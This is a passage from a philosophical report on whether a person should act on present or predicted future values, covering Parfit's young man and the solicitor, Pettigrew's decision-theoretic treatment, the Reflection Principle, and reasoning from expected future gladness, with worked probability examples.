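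Now suppose they agree about prices, but one sister wants the money and another wants to keep the garden their mother planted. The eldest listens carefully to both and then does what she herself prefers. The others do have a complaint in this case, however well she understood what they wanted.

Pettigrew draws this contrast in general terms. People with different credences are all trying to get at the truth, so someone who decides for a group by her own credences, having taken account of everyone else's, is doing her best at what they are all trying to do. If utilities are not attempts to get at a truth, people with different utilities share no such goal. Someone who uses only her own utilities gives too little weight to what the others value, and learning more about their values does not fix this. Pettigrew adds that people may measure closeness to the truth differently, so even in forming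 credences they may not have exactly the same aim.

He then applies the contrast to one person at different times. According to objectivism about value, valuing something is a way of trying to judge how valuable it really is. The utility a person assigns to an outcome is then an average of the values it might really have, weighted by her credence in each. If *OU* stands for a possible set of objective utilities and *s* for an outcome,

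*U*(*s*) = the sum, over every *OU*, of Cr(*OU* is correct) × *OU*(*s*).

On this view, a person whose values change has changed her credences about what is valuable. Her past and future selves still share her aim, so she can act on her present credences without wronging them. Pettigrew does not rely here on the fact that her present credences already include whatever she can learn from her future ones. The same is true of her credences at other times, so this fact could not single out the present ones.

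Parfit's analogy with belief therefore works well under objectivism. The young man and the solicitor disagree about how to live as two historians disagree about a date, and the young man does not treat the solicitor unfairly by acting on his own opinion. This shows only that he *may* act on it, and to show that he *must*, Parfit still needs the point that nobody can coherently rate two ideals equally while thinking one better. Even then, the analogy applies only to whether the later values are true. An objectivist who thinks distress is bad must still count the solicitor's embarrassment among the things that matter.

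Under subjectivism, the view that valuing does not aim at a truth, the analogy fails in two places. The young man cannot say that his contempt for security is closer to the truth than the solicitor's respect for it, so he needs some other sense in which one value can be better justified than another. Perhaps his contempt fits better with the rest of what he cares about, but the solicitor will be able to say the same about his own values. The solicitor also gains a complaint, because if the young man acts only on his own utilities, he is like the eldest sister when she ignores the garden.

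Pettigrew rejects the kind of objectivism that would remove the complaint, because it requires too many facts. He accepts that the destruction of the world is objectively worse than a scratch on his finger. But this objectivism also requires facts about whether a life among books is better than a life in nature, whether particle physics is more valuable than playing in a band, and exactly how much better one is than the other. If he is right, Parfit's argument may hold for some pairs of values and fail for others. It would give someone who expects to become cruel a reason not to give cruelty as much weight as their present values. But it may fail for risk and security, which look more like books and nature.

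A subjectivist could still defend priority to present values by saying that unfairness need not be irrational. On the Present-aim Theory, unfairness to the solicitor gives the young man a reason only if he cares about it or reason requires him to care. This defence partly succeeds, because Pettigrew's argument about complaints does not show that acting on one's present values alone is irrational. But Parfit claimed that *equal weighing* is irrational, and a person who weighs his future values equally to be fair has an intelligible reason for doing so.

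It is less clear that fairness applies within a single life. The sister who loses the garden may get nothing in return, but the solicitor who is embarrassed by his old petition is the same person who enjoyed signing it. That earlier pleasure may partly compensate him, though he probably won't think so while he is embarrassed.

### The comparison with toleration

People who support religious toleration regularly give weight to convictions they reject. A devout Catholic may think that Protestants are mistaken about the most important question and still oppose any law against Protestant worship. In *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*, Nagel (1987) finds this puzzling. If I believe something, I believe it to be true, so it is strange to ask me to refrain from acting on it "in deference to beliefs I think are false". Parfit finds it strange in the same way to demand that the young man give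 full weight to an ideal he thinks worthless.

Nagel asks whether liberals can justify this restraint without becoming sceptics. His examples are people who believe that abortion is morally wrong but oppose a legal ban, because they think their reasons cannot justify using state power against those who disagree, and the American Civil Liberties Union, which defended the right of Nazis to demonstrate in Skokie, although most of its supporters presumably thought the demonstration wrong. These people are still sure of their own views, but they distinguish the values they may appeal to in their own lives from those they may appeal to in justifying the use of political power.

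A Catholic can give a Protestant an equal say about the law without thinking Protestantism as likely to be true as Catholicism, and few people would call him irrational. Parfit's argument has to assume that giving a conviction equal weight in a decision always means treating it as equally justified. If the Catholic is rational, that assumption is false.

However, philosophers disagree about whether the Catholic's position is coherent. Nagel's own solution in 1987 was a kind of epistemological restraint. In certain public contexts, he argued, I should treat my convictions merely as beliefs I hold, not as truths, however sure of them I am. Joseph Raz objected in 1990 that a person cannot separate his beliefs from the truth in this way. The objection has some of the force of Moore's paradox, because from my own point of view, asking whether I believe something is much the same as asking whether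 it is true. But it applies only to those who base toleration on a special attitude to their own beliefs. The Catholic can regard his faith as true and still hold that its truth does not entitle him to force it on anyone.

He then needs to explain why other people's convictions should restrain him. Feltham, in a doctoral thesis on political neutrality, argues that neither Nagel nor the liberal theorist John Rawls explains why we should care what people believe about value. Leland and van Wietmarschen, in *Reasonableness, Intellectual Modesty, and Reciprocity in Political Justification*, argue that liberals can motivate restraint only if they require each citizen to believe that the best reasoners disagree about the matters in question. The young man might believe this about risk and security, which would give him some reason for restraint. He would have no such reason if he expected to drift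 into conservatism because he was tired and his friends had all bought houses.

Toleration also differs from prudence in a way that favours Parfit. Liberals hesitate to use force against other people, but they normally allow a person to run his own life by his own values. Signing a petition looks like an ordinary case of running one's own life. But some choices resemble legislation for a later self. If the young man signed a contract that would strip him of his savings on the day he took a respectable job, he would be using the law against a later self who disagreed with him.

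Sebo (2014), in *Utilitarianism, Multiplicity, and Liberalism*, defends toleration within a single person on different grounds. He focuses on people whose values vary between situations, such as a woman who thinks at work that she should take a promotion and thinks at home that she should take a demotion to see more of her family. She may be indecisive or half-hearted about whatever she chooses. But Sebo argues that varying values also let people try out different ways of living and learn from them, as John Stuart Mill thought a diverse society could. Someone who wants to maximise utility should therefore not try to impose a single conception of the good life on herself in every situation.

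This gives a person a reason to tolerate a value she rejects without supposing that the value has any merit. But it is less help to a man of twenty-five than to the woman with the promotion. She goes home every evening, so she can use each of her outlooks to revise the other and gradually move towards what they agree on. The young man will be forty-five only once, and he will not then be able to go back and decide about the petition again.

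### Planning health care over a lifetime

Philosophers of medicine have used Parfit's argument in a dispute about how much health care to provide at different ages. The young pay more into a health system than they take out, and the old take out more than they pay in. Norman Daniels argues that this need not be unfair, because everyone who lives long enough will be both young and old. He proposes treating the problem as one of prudence. Each person has a fair share of health care to budget over a lifetime, and a rational planner will care equally about every part of that lifetime.

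The budget is much harder to draw up if the planner's values will change. The American judge Richard Posner gave his mother as an example. At sixty-five she said she would rather be dead than a frail old woman in a wheelchair. Twenty years later she was one, and she obviously wanted to live. A critic of Daniels uses Parfit's remark about the worthless and the contemptible to argue that such a woman could not rationally have equal concern for all stages of her life.

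Daniels's answer to this kind of case is that a prudent planner should set aside the values of any particular age and secure goods that are useful whatever she comes to value, such as liberty, opportunity and income. This lets her live at each age by the values she has at the time. He thinks a planner who insists on her present values is being dogmatic.

The critic replies that what Daniels calls dogmatism is simply commitment. A convinced socialist who expects to become a conservative cannot be indifferent between helping and hindering the change. Keeping one's options open is sensible if one expects to grow wiser, but people also become more selfish or more timid, and nobody can know that their later view will be better. The critic concludes that prudence does not require equal concern for every stage of life. It would not be irrational for the woman of sixty-five to bind herself to refuse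 treatment at eighty-five, although by then the decision would look very imprudent to her. When a person's values conflict in this way, no plan is prudent from the standpoint of her whole life.

Unlike Parfit, the critic concludes only that the woman *may* put her present values first. This is easier to defend in her case than the claim that she must, because at sixty-five she could have had good reasons not to bind herself. She might have thought life in a wheelchair undignified and still have cared whether the old woman in it was enjoying her lunch. She might also have thought someone of eighty-five should decide for herself whether to go on living.

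She may not even have changed her mind about what is valuable. Perhaps at sixty-five she expected to be miserable in a wheelchair, and then found that she was not. In that case she made a bad forecast, and Parfit's argument about values does not apply to her.

Posner thinks that prudence cannot settle how to divide health care between the young and the old. He doubts that it would be right to withhold expensive treatment from very old people because they agreed to this when they were younger. He regards the person who agreed as in important respects a different self from the one who would suffer. One can share his doubt without accepting that there are two selves. Even if the woman who made the agreement is the same person who now wants the treatment, her earlier opinion of life at eighty-five is a poor reason for refusing to ask what she thinks of it now.

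## When a predicted change of values is evidence about value

At eighty-five Posner's mother knew what life in a wheelchair was like, which she had only imagined at sixty-five. Her later view deserved attention partly because she was in a better position to judge, apart from her comfort or her right to a say. The young man with the petition may think the same about the solicitor he expects to become. By forty-five he will have watched several friends live for risk and seen how it turned out. If he will come to love security partly because of what he has learned, then predicting this change gives him evidence at twenty-five that security is worth more than he now thinks.

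Parfit's reply to the person who expects to grow wiser applies here. If the young man can predict this particular change and thinks the later belief will be better justified, he has "in effect already changed" his mind. He then gives the later belief priority because it is now one of his present beliefs.

### Knowing the verdict but not the grounds

This reply is most convincing when the person foresees the reasons for the change as well as the change itself. Suppose the young man realises that his parents have no savings and that he will have to pay for their care. He can already see why he will value money at forty-five, so he has no reason to wait twenty years before valuing it.

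Now suppose his older relatives, including those who were wildest in their youth, all tell him that he will come to prefer security and that he will be right, but none can give him a reason he finds convincing. If he trusts them, he should become more confident that security is the better ideal, much as someone can believe a theorem because mathematicians have proved it, without being able to follow the proof. His judgement has changed, as Parfit says it must, but he may still find security completely unattractive.

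Parfit allows for a similar gap between believing and caring when he discusses someone who thinks he is growing less wise. That person would keep his earlier beliefs, "even if I care less". The young man may likewise believe in security before he cares about it. If values are judgements, Parfit's reply is correct about the young man's values, but it leaves him with an ideal whose appeal he cannot yet see.

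The young man may know even less than this. Perhaps his relatives tell him only that nobody keeps the ideals they had at twenty-five, and their own ideals changed in different ways, since one became a monk and another a banker. Parfit's reply does not apply here, because the young man has no particular verdict to adopt. He might still wonder whether he should be less sure of his present ideals. To answer that, he needs a rule that connects his present confidence in them with the confidence he expects to have later.

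### The Reflection Principle

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed such a rule for beliefs in 1984. According to his Reflection Principle, your credence in a claim *A*, given that you will later have credence *r* in it, should also be *r*. If Cr₀ stands for your credences now and Cr₁ for your credences later,

Cr₀(*A* | Cr₁(*A*) = *r*) = *r*.

It follows that your present credence should equal the average of your possible later credences, weighted by how likely you think each is. In one of Pettigrew's examples, you think it equally likely that tomorrow you will be 60 per cent or 70 per cent confident of rain on Saturday, so you should be 65 per cent confident now. The rule is attractive because tomorrow you will have all the information you have today and probably more.

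An objectivist about value can apply the same rule to values. Let *q* again be the judgement that a life of risk is better than a life of security. If the young man is certain that at forty-five his credence in *q* will be 0.2, Reflection requires a credence of 0.2 today, so he no longer accepts *q*. This is Parfit's reply in numerical form. The rule also covers predictions that are less than certain. If the young man thinks there is a 0.8 chance that his credence will fall to 0.2, and a 0.2 chance that it will be 0.9, his credence now should be

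0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34.

If an agent expects his credence in *q* to change but has no idea in which direction, he may have no reason to revise it now. Suppose his credence is 0.6 and he thinks it equally likely to become 0.9 or 0.3. The average of those is 0.6, his current credence.

Expecting to be persuaded is different from having been persuaded, but it can still be a reason to become less confident now. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) discusses a scientist at a small-town university who believes she has strong evidence for a ground-breaking hypothesis. She also knows that most scientists like her come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs thinks the scientist should lower her confidence immediately, before the contrary evidence arrives, provided she expects that evidence to be true and not misleading. I find this persuasive, because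 what happened to other scientists' discoveries is already evidence about hers, even though she cannot say what is wrong with her hypothesis.

Parfit's argument concerns someone who expects to hold values he now rejects. Under Reflection, however, the surer a person is that he will come to reject an ideal firmly, the less he can accept it now. If the young man applied Reflection to all his value judgements, he could not find security contemptible while being certain that he would become convinced of its value. Parfit's example therefore requires someone who does not fully trust his later judgement, so the important question is when such distrust is reasonable.

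### Effie and the army

Where Reflection does hold, Pettigrew proves that an objectivist need not choose between present and expected future values, because both give the same result. His proof also uses an Independence Principle, that which values are correct has no bearing on which state of the world will obtain. For every state *s* and every possible set of objective utilities *OU*,

Cr(*s* | *OU* is correct) = Cr(*s*).

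Let *V*(*a*) be the expected value of an act *a* by the agent's present credences, both about the world and about what is valuable. Let Cr₁, Cr₂ and so on be the credences she might have at some later time, and *V*₁(*a*), *V*₂(*a*) and so on the expected values of the same act by those credences. Pettigrew's Theorem 5.1.1 is that

*V*(*a*) = the sum, over every *i*, of Cr(Crᵢ will be my credences) × *V*ᵢ(*a*).

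All the credences here are those the agent has on the supposition that she does *a*.

The proof starts by writing *V*(*a*) as a sum over every pairing of a state with a set of utilities, where each term is Cr(*s*) × Cr(*OU* is correct) × *OU*(*s*). The product of the first two factors is her credence in the pair, by the Independence Principle. That credence is the average of her possible later credences in the same pair, by Reflection. Grouping the terms by later self then gives the average of the later values. This last step requires each later self to satisfy the Independence Principle too, which Pettigrew assumes but does not state.

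His example is Effie, who is twenty and deciding whether to enlist in the army. She is indifferent now, but she has noticed that people develop strong views about army life during their twenties. She expects that by thirty she will either admire it or disapprove of it, thinks the two equally likely, and believes that her decision will not affect which happens. She now has a credence of 0.5 in each of two sets of objective utilities. Enlisting is worth 9 on the first set and 1 on the second, while staying out is worth 5 on both. If she comes to admire the army, her credence in the first set will rise to 0.9, and if she comes to disapprove, it will fall to 0.1.

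| | Credence that enlisting is worth 9 | Enlist | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effie now | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Effie at thirty, admiring | 0.9 | 8.2 | 5 |
| Effie at thirty, disapproving | 0.1 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Average of the two at thirty | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |

The 8.2 is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1, and the 1.8 is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1. (Pettigrew's 2018 draft gives the later values of staying out as 1.8 and 8.2, but by its own figures both are 5.) Effie gets 5 for each option whether she consults her present values or averages her possible future ones, so taking full account of her future values leaves her as undecided as before.

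### What waiting is worth

Effie could also put off the decision. Suppose the army will still take her at thirty and that she loses nothing by waiting. If she has come to admire army life, she will enlist, which will be worth 8.2 by her credences at that time. If she has come to disapprove, she will stay out, which will be worth 5. Since she thinks these equally likely, waiting is now worth

0.5 × 8.2 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.6.

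Enlisting or staying out at once would be worth only 5, so she should be willing to give up anything less than 1.6 to wait.

Her gain illustrates a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes it as a proof that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it, and reports that Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson had both anticipated Good's argument. More exactly, choosing after seeing the evidence never has lower expected utility than choosing before, and it has higher expected utility if the evidence might change the choice. If Effie waits, she can choose the better option in each case, and the average of those results cannot be lower than the average result of the best single choice she could make now.

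The theorem applies to agents who conditionalize. When such an agent learns *E*, her new credence in *A* is her earlier credence in *A* given *E*, which is Cr(*A* and *E*) divided by Cr(*E*). *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the result to evidence that doesn't make the agent certain of anything. The extension suits questions of value, since ten years of friendship with soldiers might well change Effie's opinion of army life without making her certain of any one fact.

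A person who waits for this reason defers to her later self in practice, because she lets that self make the choice. Yet she is following her present values, by which waiting is the best of her three options. The young man might do the same if the petition stayed open for twenty years, but it will probably close on Friday. Choices between ways of life are also hard to postpone without losing something. If he spends his twenties keeping both risk and security available, he will live rather cautiously, and will have given up much of the life of risk by the time he decides whether it was worth having.

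The figure of 6.6 also depends on Effie's trust in what she will think at thirty. Suppose she believed that her opinion of the army would depend on fashion and not on the army's merits. She would now value enlisting at 5 even if she later came to admire the army, so waiting would be worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 5 and she would gain nothing by it.

### Later judgement that one does not trust

The clearest case of a later belief that deserves no trust comes from the philosopher David Christensen, whose example Briggs reports. Christensen imagines a drug called LSQ that makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose you know that you are about to take it. Reflection would require you to be 99 per cent confident already that you can fly. This is absurd, because the drug will change your belief without giving you any evidence about flying.

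Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a betting argument. Suppose your credence that you can fly is 0.01 today and will be 0.99 tomorrow, and a ticket pays £1 if you can fly. You would sell the ticket for a penny today and buy it back for 99 pence tomorrow, losing 98 pence whether or not you can fly.

Briggs accepts that this can happen but argues that it reveals self-doubt, the suspicion that some of your beliefs are or will be faulty, rather than incoherence in your present credences. *Diachronic Dutch Books* explains the distinction by comparing someone who believes a contradiction with someone who believes that he believes one. The second person may be mistaken about himself, but his belief could be true. Similarly, a person who expects to take LSQ is right to expect trouble, and would make things worse by adopting the drugged belief in advance.

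Van Fraassen (1995) observes that most of his critics' examples resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgement when he heard the Sirens. He restates Reflection without the argument from betting, and in a form that also covers vague opinions. Hardly anyone has a credence of exactly 0.6 that a life of risk is better, so a principle restricted to precise credences would be of little use for questions of value.

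Briggs's own solution is to restrict Reflection to people who satisfy two conditions:

- They are certain that, whatever evidence they receive, they will respond to it as their present credences recommend.
- They are certain that whatever they come to accept as evidence will be true.

With some idealising assumptions, such as perfect knowledge of one's own present credences, this restricted principle follows from the axioms of probability. Few people satisfy the conditions exactly, so Briggs also gives a formula for partial trust. Let *D* be the amount by which you expect a later credence *r* to exceed what your evidence will by then support. Then

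Cr₀(*A* | Cr₁(*A*) = *r*) = *r* − *D*.

Suppose, for example, that you are 90 per cent sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. He is so persuasive that if he reports heads, you will be certain of it. But he may only be guessing, in which case he has an even chance of being right, so the chance that a report of heads is true is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. Your credence in heads now, given that you will become certain of it, should therefore be 0.95 rather than 1.

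Effie can use the same formula to decide how much waiting is worth. Suppose that if she comes to admire the army, her credence will be 0.9, which is higher by *D* than what she has learned supports. Suppose also that if she comes to disapprove, her credence will be too low by the same amount.

| *D* | Credence she should now assign, given later admiration | Value of enlisting in that case | Value of waiting |
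|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

In the last row, later admiration would be evidence *against* army life. She might believe, for instance, that people mostly come to admire the army after losing the ability to think for themselves. Waiting would then be worse than deciding now, and she should try to stop her later self from choosing. This does not contradict Good's theorem, because she does not expect to respond correctly to her evidence.

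The first of Briggs's conditions matters most for changes of value, because it requires the later self to reason by the standards the person has today. Briggs illustrates a change in standards with an agnostic who is considering enrolling at a university where all the professors believe that people may choose what to believe. She expects to become confident there that God exists. She should disregard that prediction if she thinks the university will ruin her judgement, take it seriously if she thinks it will make her sensitive to evidence she now overlooks, and move partway towards that belief if she thinks it will do some of each. The young man faces the same three possibilities when he considers what twenty years of legal practice will do to his judgement, and he can decide among them only by his present standards.

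Forgetting can change someone's values too. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines a man who has just eaten sushi for breakfast and knows that in a year he will doubt that he did. He should not doubt it now. But Elga thinks he can still be guided by his later judgement if he asks what his later self would believe when given the information he will by then have lost. If *X* is that information and Cr′ stands for the later credences,

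Cr(*H* | my later credences are Cr′) = Cr′(*H* | *X*).

Suppose the young man wants to abolish inherited wealth because he has spent a year working in a hostel for the homeless. At forty-five he will barely remember that year. If he will oppose the petition only because he has forgotten the hostel, his later opposition is no evidence about inheritance. If he would still oppose it after someone vividly reminded him of the hostel, he has more reason to wonder whether his present view is right.

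### Corruption

In an example of Pettigrew's, Fernando must decide whether to have his pension scheme give a tenth of his pension to effective charities once he retires. If he opts in, he cannot reverse the decision. He now thinks that giving to charity is better than leaving more to his children, but he knows he will think the opposite when he retires. The Reflection principle would require him to already hold the view he will have in retirement.

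Pettigrew first tries a weaker principle, which requires a person to follow Reflection only when he knows that his later credences will be rational and that he will reach them by a rational process. Pettigrew thinks it natural to say that Fernando's credences will shift irrationally and end up irrational, so Fernando may disregard them and opt in. This is the right advice for someone who has correctly diagnosed the change, but it is much less clear that Fernando has. He may expect to favour his children because old people become selfish on behalf of their families, or because by then he will know that one of his children cannot work. If the second explanation is true and he assumes the first merely because he dislikes where the change will lead, he will dismiss as irrational a change that comes from learning something new.

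Parfit thinks corruption is common enough to take seriously. People lose their ideals, and their judgement often deteriorates. He observes that many poets make worse selections of their own poems in each successive edition. A poet of seventy who knows this about himself should give more weight to the choice he made at forty. He still gives priority to what he now accepts, because he now believes that his earlier choice was better. Spohn (2023) generalises van Fraassen's principle to produce a backward-looking counterpart, which would be the natural rule for such a poet. The solicitor who suspects that comfort has blunted his conscience might likewise trust his younger self's opinion of the petition over his present one.

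Parfit thinks that, in general, it is no safer to assume we grow wiser than to assume we grow more foolish. This uncertainty does not justify giving equal weight to all one's values, though Parfit mentions that doing so may seem a fair compromise. Someone who cannot tell whether he is improving may still have reason to trust some of his later verdicts more than others. The young man might expect to know more about money at forty-five but care less about injustice. He should then let the views he will hold as a solicitor influence him on saving, but largely ignore them on the poor.

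### Franklin's two rankings

Fernando's partner Franklin has a different pension scheme. He can give a tenth of his pension to health charities or educational charities, or keep it. He now ranks health above education, and both above keeping the money. From watching his family and friends grow older, he knows that by retirement he will rank education above health. Both rankings seem reasonable to him, and he expects to move from one to the other in a reasonable way, so he does not regard the change as a decline.

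Franklin violates even the weaker principle. Pettigrew argues that Franklin may still be rational, and supports this with a case that doesn't involve values. Suppose your evidence about the stock market permits any credence between 0.44 and 0.47 that it will crash next month. Your credence is 0.45 now, and you know that it will drift up to 0.46 over the next two hours, although you will learn nothing new. You have no obligation to adopt the later credence early, because it will be no better informed than your present one. Some philosophers would reject this example because they think that any body of evidence permits only one response.

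If Franklin is possible, he is a problem for Parfit's argument as well as for Reflection. The argument assumes that holding a value means thinking it better justified than the rivals one rejects, but Franklin ranks health first while thinking the opposite ranking equally well justified. A defender of Parfit can answer that Franklin must still think his own ranking is more likely to be correct, or he would not hold it, so it would be odd for him to treat the two as equally likely. But this gives him no ground for calling his later values worthless or contemptible, and he might reasonably split the money if the scheme allowed it.

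Pettigrew says that Franklin should first take account of what he knows about his later view, then act on the resulting credences. Doing so may preserve his ranking of the two charities, reverse it, or bring them closer together, so Pettigrew does not say which one Franklin should choose.

### A room of later selves

Pettigrew adapts a puzzle by Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec that lets us calculate how much a later self's verdict should count. In the puzzle, you are in a room with nine of your later selves. All ten of you have the same evidence but use different methods to reason about it. On every question, nine of you reach the same conclusion and one dissents, and the nine are always right. Nobody can predict who will dissent, and over time each of you dissents on a tenth of the questions.

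You think about some hypothesis and conclude that it is true. Since you are right nine times in ten, your credence is 0.9. You then pick one of the later selves at random, and she tells you that the hypothesis is false.

If the hypothesis is true, you are in the majority and exactly one of the other nine dissents, so your chance of picking her was 1/9. If it is false, you are the odd one out and all nine disagree with you, so the chance of picking someone who disagrees was 1. By Bayes' theorem, your credence in the hypothesis should now be

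(1/9 × 0.9) ÷ (1/9 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) = 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5.

Pettigrew models the case on drawing a ball from an urn of ten and uses chances of 1/10 and 9/10 instead, which also give 0.5. If the self you picked had agreed with you, your credence should have risen to 1, because no other self agrees with the odd one out.

Reflection would instead have required you to adopt the other self's credence in the hypothesis, moving to 0.1 if that self dissents and staying at 0.9 if it agrees. Both would be mistakes, although all of these selves are rational. You should move to 0.5, halfway between your credences, if the other self dissents, and above 0.9 if it agrees.

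Your present credence is still an average, but now of the credences you might have after hearing her answer. Before you ask, the chance that the self you pick will disagree is 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2. The average is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9, which is your credence now. Pettigrew points out that this equality follows from the probability axioms alone, whereas Reflection adds the disputed claim that you should adopt the later credence once you know it.

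Franklin, too, can learn something from the fact that he will rank education first, even though he already knew that reasonable people could do so. In the puzzle, you knew before you asked anyone in the room that a reasonable self might disagree with you, but you still learned something when the self you happened to pick did.

Outside the room, nobody has a record of how often his later selves were right about what is worthwhile. The young man has to estimate for himself how his later verdict is connected with the truth. Suppose his credence in *q* is 0.7. In the earlier choice between the circus and the permanent post, this made the circus worth 7 and the post worth 6. He now becomes sure that he will reject *q* by forty-five. He thinks many people do this from mere tiredness, so that even if *q* is true the chance of his rejecting it is 0.4, but that if *q* is false the chance is 0.8. His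 credence in *q* should fall to

(0.7 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.28 ÷ 0.52, or about 0.54.

The circus is now worth 5.4 and the post 9.2, so he takes the post, even though he still thinks risk is slightly more likely than not to be the better ideal. If he had thought himself just as likely to reject *q* whether or not it was true, his credence would have stayed at 0.7 and he would have joined the circus.

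These estimates are hard to make impartially. The young man might say that every change in his values since he was fifteen has been an improvement, and infer that the next one will be too. But he is judging those changes by the values they produced, and he would probably have approved of them wherever they had led. Elga makes a similar objection to someone who assumes that his friend was usually wrong when they disagreed about a series of horse races, and concludes that he is the better judge.

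We can just as easily dismiss a predicted change of values too quickly. Elga argues that we seldom treat someone as an equally good judge of a question if we think she is wrong about many related ones. The solicitor will differ from the young man about money, marriage and politics as well as risk, so the young man will think him a poor judge of all of them. A large change of values will therefore seem to him weaker evidence than a small one, even if he would learn more during it.

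### Whether this is still deference

When the young man takes the post because of the verdict he predicts his later self will reach, he is deferring in the sense this report has used. He relies on the solicitor without having worked out for himself what is wrong with a life of risk, much as one relies on a weather forecaster without knowing exactly what the forecaster has seen.

The young man can defer to the solicitor even though he acted on his own present credence of 0.54, since anyone who reasonably trusts an expert also relies on their own opinion. Elga says that he would believe his local forecaster if she predicted snow, but would conclude that she was crazy if she predicted a rain of eggplants. His own beliefs limit how far he defers to her. Likewise, the young man would stop deferring to the solicitor if he learned that the solicitor was going to admire cruelty.

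The young man can defer to his future values in this way and still give priority to his present ones, because his present beliefs determine how much the later values count. This does not help the Self-interest Theory. The desire-fulfilment version of that theory requires him to count his later desire for security in full, even if he is certain that a drug will cause it. If he instead treats the desire as evidence about what is valuable, it counts for nothing in that case, and for very little if fatigue will cause it.

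All this assumes that values can be objectively right or wrong. If subjectivism is true, the solicitor's love of security cannot be evidence that security is objectively better, but it may still be evidence about the young man himself. On the deliberative version of the Present-aim Theory, the young man's reasons depend on what he would want now if he knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. Because the solicitor will know some of those facts, his preferences may be a good sign of what the young man would want if he knew them too. They are a worse sign if the solicitor will also have changed in ways that new information doesn't explain, since he may then want security for reasons that would not move him at twenty-five, even if he were well informed.

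## When the choice itself changes the chooser's values

Effie believed that enlisting would not affect whether she came to admire the army. Few large decisions are like that. Recruits tend to come to respect soldiering, and parents love whichever children they have. Suppose a law firm offers the young man a traineeship, and he expects to value security at forty-five only if he accepts. He can predict that he will be glad if he accepts. But the job would make him glad whether or not he was right to take it, so he learns very little from the prediction.

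### Gladness as evidence

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes trying to decide one evening whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that if she worked she would be glad of it the next day, and concluded that she should work. This seems sensible. Suppose she began by thinking that either might equally well be the better use of the evening. Suppose also that the chance of her being glad she had worked was 0.9 if working was better, and 0.3 if the film was. When she predicts that she would be glad, her credence that working is better should rise to

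(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

The young man can do the same calculation for the traineeship. He has a 0.95 chance of being glad he chose the law, whether it is the better or the worse life for him, because over twenty years among solicitors he will learn to approve of what they do. Learning that he would be glad should therefore leave his credence that the law is the better life unchanged.

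Harman sets aside cases in which the later gladness would be unreasonable or would rest on misleading evidence. Nobody should take a drug merely because it would make them happy with the terrible choices it led them to make. She is more interested in gladness that is reasonable when it comes. One of her examples is a girl of fourteen who is thinking of having a baby. The girl should wait, even though as a grown woman she could reasonably be glad that her son exists, while admitting that her life would have gone much better if she had waited.

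Pettigrew offers a similar case. Deborah wants a child but has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months there will be no such risk, though she will have a different child. She strongly prefers to wait. However, if she conceives now she will come to love that particular child so much that she would not exchange him for any other. She might therefore reason as follows:

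1. If I become pregnant now, I shall be glad I did.
2. So it is permissible for me to become pregnant now.

She could not conclude that she *must* become pregnant now, because she will also be glad if she waits. Pettigrew argues that even the weaker conclusion does not follow. Some invented numbers help show why.

| | Value of the child conceived now | Value of the child conceived later |
|---|---|---|
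| Deborah today | 2 | 10 |
| Deborah, if she conceives now | 20 | 5 |
| Deborah, if she waits | 5 | 20 |

If Deborah conceives now, she will value the child she has at 20 and the one she might have had at 5, so she will be glad she didn't wait. Pettigrew thinks she should instead compare how much she will value the child she has if she conceives now with how much she will value the child she has if she waits. Both values are 20, so her future values don't favour either option. The argument that she will be glad also leaves out her present values. These clearly favour waiting, so she should wait.

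Even someone with no present preference can be misled by the wrong comparison. Pettigrew imagines choosing between a bleak novel and a cheerful one, knowing that he will get caught up in whichever he reads and be glad he picked it. If he reads the bleak one, it will lower his spirits so much that he will place a low value on having read it, and a still lower one on having read the other. If he reads the cheerful one, he will place a high value on having read it. He should therefore read the cheerful one, even though he would be glad of either choice.

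Harman thinks the mistake is to infer "I should prefer it now" from "I shall reasonably prefer this later". The inference would be sound if a counterpart of the Reflection Principle held for desires, but she argues that it does not. Beliefs are meant to be true whenever a person holds them, so a person can treat a later belief as an expert's. But what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom one loves. Only love for the child who will fall ill would make it reasonable for Deborah to prefer that child, and she does not yet love either child.

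Harman also applies this to the parents of a deaf baby, who might refuse him a cochlear implant because they expect to love the deaf adult he would become. She assumes that being deaf is worse than being able to hear. Many deaf people would dispute this, and Pettigrew disagrees with her analysis of the writing on disability. The examples of Deborah and the girl of fourteen do not depend on this assumption.

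Pettigrew and Harman disagree more sharply about ordinary cases. Pettigrew concludes that reasoning from future gladness is always mistaken, even when he uses it to get himself to go for a run. Harman regards it as a good guide unless the person knows of something that defeats it, such as a future attachment. Usually the fact that makes an act better is also what will make the agent glad of it. If the later gladness is only evidence that the act is better, Harman is right, as the calculation about her paper shows. Pettigrew's criticism applies to someone who thinks the gladness makes the act right. Harman points out that a desire-satisfaction theory of well-being does imply this, so a defender of the desire-fulfilment version of the Self-interest Theory (S) needs to get the comparison right.

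Parfit's argument does not explain why Deborah should wait. It applies to values that a person now rejects, and Deborah does not reject her future love. She expects to be right to love whichever child she has, and would think badly of herself if she didn't love that child. She can put her present preference first without thinking that her later one will be a mistake.

### Choices regretted either way

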